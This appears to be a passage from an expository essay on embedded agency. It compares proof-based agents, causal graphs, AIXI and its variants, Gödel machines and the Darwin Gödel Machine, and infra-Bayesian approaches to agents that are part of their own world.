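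Playing chicken also makes the agent reason about strange structures. The axioms of arithmetic are true in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these structures an extra number counts as a proof that the agent won't take a certain action. The rule then makes the agent take that action. Suppose option 1 gives the top prize, unless there is a proof that the agent won't choose it, in which case it gives the lowest. Option 2 always gives the middle prize. There is no real proof that the agent won't choose option 1, so choosing it would get the agent the top prize. But the agent chooses option 1 only in structures with a fake proof, where it gets the lowest prize. The agent therefore chooses option 2. Stronger axioms avoid this example, but we can construct a similar one for them.

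An agent could instead learn the effects of its actions by occasionally choosing at random, in a way it cannot predict. *Embedded Agency* objects that an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habitual one. For example, an employer who can read an applicant's source code might overlook a random, one-off theft but would never hire a habitual thief. An agent that learnt only from its random thefts would underestimate how much being a habitual thief reduces its chances of being hired.

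### Treating the action as an input

Soares and Fallenstein describe a modern version of the method that McCarthy and Hayes applied to the unstruck match. It uses a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. We cut the arrows that lead into the agent's action, set the action to 5 and then to 10, and calculate the result each time. This gives the right answer, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the agent isn't proving anything about its own choice.

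Soares and Fallenstein compare graphs with proof search as ways of formalising UDT. Their comparison is the closest that research on embedded agents comes to McAllester's contrast, although they don't describe it as a choice between models and axioms.

A graph has its own drawbacks. It requires representing the agent's action as a single node, which is difficult if the agent is a large collection of transistors or runs on several machines. The graph can also omit logical connections. Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

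In the causal graph, neither player's action influences the other's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. Many decision theorists think this is the rational choice. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, because the two programs are identical and can't make different choices.

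An agent that searches for proofs finds no proof that it can get 3, but it can prove "if I cooperate, I get 2", so it cooperates. Nobody has to tell it where its copy is, because the copy's action follows from the axioms. A modeller can get the same result by adding a node for the shared program, with arrows to both players, but somebody must first recognise that the programs are the same, even if they are written in different programming languages.

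Proof search handles chance poorly. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better, but the proof-based agent cannot prove the outcome of either action, so it has no basis for choosing. A graph can represent these probabilities easily, but someone must first construct the correct graph.

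### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that considers every program that could be its environment. Each program ν takes the agent's actions as inputs and gives probabilities for its observations and rewards, which together are its percepts. If the shortest description of ν is K(ν) bits long, ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so a program that is two bits shorter counts four times as much. AIXI combines all the programs into one mixture:

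ξ(percepts given actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts given actions)

AIXI gives less weight to programs that predict badly as evidence comes in. It always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward according to its weighted mixture of programs, assuming that it will keep choosing this way.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this mixture a "world model". The term fits because the mixture is a single object that gives a probability for every outcome of every sequence of actions. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that logical reasoning "plays no direct role" in his theory. He thought early AI research had chosen the wrong paradigm, deductive logic, and named Nilsson among its advocates. He admitted that this history was a caricature, and he was contrasting deduction with learning from experience. A universal agent doesn't need a model of its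 environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes one that uses a similar mixture to predict its future rewards directly.

AIXI has no trouble choosing between the $5 and the $10. The correct program takes the agent's choice as an input and pays out the chosen amount. Once this program has most of the weight, AIXI compares the two inputs and takes the $10, without ever having to assume something false about its own choice.

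AIXI is not in the class of environments it considers. A computer can run the programs that define those environments, or at least approximate their probabilities from below, but it can't do either for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

A simpler agent would not solve this problem. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) describes an environment that runs the agent's program to predict its next action and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent does something else. The agent gets 0 at every step, although a different action would have earned 1. If a computer can run the agent, it can also run this environment, so no computable agent can learn to do well in every computable environment, even on average in the long run. This argument doesn't apply to AIXI,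 which isn't computable, but Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails in other environments because it eventually stops exploring.

AIXI can still predict well despite being outside its own class. If a 20-bit program predicts the world well, the mixture's total prediction loss is at most 20 bits more than that program's, whether or not the world is computable. But *Embedded Agency* warns that the mixture's weights may swing between programs forever when the true environment is outside the class, and that the known guarantees about AIXI's actions require it to be in the class. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) likewise says that Bayesian agents typically work well only under this condition.

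We could try to put the agent into its own model by letting the programs predict its actions as well as its percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result joint AIXI and test it in a world where the action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards so far falls towards zero. On such a sequence it never reliably learns this simple rule, whereas AIXI's ordinary mixture does. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. If we rescale its probabilities so that they always add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment.

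Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues developed. The agent's hypotheses are programs that can query an oracle about programs that query the same oracle. The oracle can answer at random when any definite answer would cause a paradox, much as a good rock-paper-scissors player moves at random. A version of AIXI with this oracle belongs to its own hypothesis class, so it can consider worlds that contain copies of itself. A computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, but the agent still needs unlimited computing time.

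### Why a complete model doesn't fit

A robot with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n memory states. If the rest of the world has another m bits, the whole world has 2^(n+m) states. With only ten bits outside the robot, an average of 1,024 world states correspond to each memory state, so the robot can't always know exactly which state the world is in. It can still know its own source code, because a program can contain a description of itself, and it can often compress what it knows about a world that has regular patterns.

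More memory doesn't solve the problem of self-reference. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction, when the builders will look at the map and make sure that it is wrong. No map that shows a definite route can be right, but an axiomatiser can still describe the situation by writing the true sentence "the road will not follow the route on the map".

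Axioms have a similar limit. Suppose a door opens if and only if the axioms do *not* prove that it will open. If they proved it, the door would stay closed, and they would have proved something false. So if the axioms are sound, they don't prove it, and the door opens. This is an instance of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. We can conclude that the door will open only by assuming that the axioms are sound, which the axioms themselves cannot prove.

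### Proof or tests for an agent that rewrites itself

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the change is useful. Its axioms describe:

- its hardware, for example that the address of the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere;
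- its rewards, for example that the total goes up by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11";
- whatever is known about its environment;
- the program it starts with.

The axioms about the environment can be very weak. They might state only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, so the machine can use axioms to reason about a whole class of world models.

Before changing its program, the machine has to prove that making the change now leads to a higher expected reward than leaving the program as it is. Leaving it would let the machine keep looking for better changes, so the proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for one. Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal for this reason. The full theorem compares two versions of the machine's state that differ only in the bit that determines whether the machine makes the change. This treats the decision as an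 input, as in the causal graph, even though the rest of the description consists of axioms.

The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. It may also have difficulty trusting a new version of itself that acts on proofs from the same axioms. A proof that everything those axioms prove is true would help, but by Löb's theorem consistent axioms can't prove this about themselves in general.

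In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove, for most changes, that the change is beneficial. Their system starts with one coding agent, built on a fixed language model. At each of 80 iterations, the system selects an agent from an archive. That agent studies its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

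The tests come from SWE-bench, which consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages:

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
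| SWE-bench, with a newer language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The best Polyglot agent did worse on the full benchmark than on the tasks used in the search, probably in part because the search favoured agents that happened to suit those tasks. But the improvement wasn't just luck, because much of it carried over to new tasks and a different language model.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of earlier agents, so that each change built on the latest working version, a bad change made later progress harder. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guided by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

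Zhang and colleagues contrast proof with evidence, rather than axioms with models. Their benchmark is more like a model because it stands in for the agent's future work, but they run the agent on it and count successes instead of calculating anything from it. This works only if the benchmark measures what matters, and they warn that changes that improve the score could also make the agent less safe. The system can't change the part of itself that manages the archive of agents and selects the parents of new ones.

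### Partial descriptions

A description of the world can specify some things and leave others open, which is useful if the world contains something too complicated for the agent to model. Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit copies the one before it. The odd-numbered bits come from another agent, and no computer can predict them. A theorem about sequences like this shows that a mixture of computable hypotheses may never reliably learn the copying rule, and Wyeth and Hutter's result about joint AIXI comes from that theorem. Yet we can state the rule in one axiom, ∀n [bit(2n) = bit(2n−1)], which leaves the odd bits open.

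Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism partly to deal with worlds that an agent can't fully model. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward. The full definition attaches extra numbers to the distributions so that the agent's plans remain consistent as it learns. In our example, one hypothesis contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be copies.

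Suppose the agent scores 1 for predicting a bit correctly, 0 for a mistake and 0.6 for passing. It can predict every even bit correctly. On the odd bits, even a random guess guarantees an average of only 0.5, so the agent passes. It therefore averages 0.8 per bit, however complicated the other agent is.

A hypothesis of this kind picks out a class of possibilities, as a theory does, but it also contains the probabilities an agent needs to calculate expected rewards. Like an interval MDP, it guarantees little if the set is too large. Kosoy and Appel proposed the approach as a theory of learning, not as a compromise between axioms and models. In 2021 Kosoy extended it to agents that are part of the physical world and called the extension infra-Bayesian physicalism.

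### What a goal refers to

In the door's Markov chain, the reward belongs to the state "open". This is harmless as long as "open" corresponds to something in the world, but a model's states may be mere labels. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives an example with a good state, which has reward 1, and a bad state, which has reward 0. The agent has two actions. On one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state. On the other hypothesis, the reverse is true. The agent observes the same thing whatever happens, so it can never find out which action is better.

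Kosoy says the problem is that these states are "just abstract labels in a model". She proposes defining a state by the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from then on, for every way it might act. If no experiment can distinguish two states, they count as the same state and have the same reward. The Kripke structure in which we drew the open world twice is a similar case. A goal that gave a reward of 1 to one copy and 0 to the other would depend only on how we drew the structure.

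The agent doesn't have to see its reward directly. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it has to do an experiment to find out whether gold is heavier. She proved that for every reward function of the kind she considers, there is an experiment whose average result equals the reward at the time the experiment began.

An axiomatiser would state the goal as a sentence, such as "the person is alive tomorrow". This doesn't tie the goal to the states of one particular model, but somebody still has to specify what the words refer to. Otherwise the goal could be satisfied by something irrelevant, just as the theory about three sprinters was also true of the numbers 3, 4 and 5. If the agent later describes the world in terms of particles, somebody has to translate "person" and "alive" into those terms. Peter de Blanc studied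 this problem in 2011 under the name "ontological crises". Kosoy avoids the translation by defining goals through observations, which every description of the agent's world has to predict.

Her approach doesn't seem to cover goals that require the agent's own destruction. For example, a bodyguard robot might have to sacrifice itself to save someone. The goal is easy to state in a sentence, and the robot could plan for it using axioms about what happens after it is gone, but it could never observe whether the person survived.
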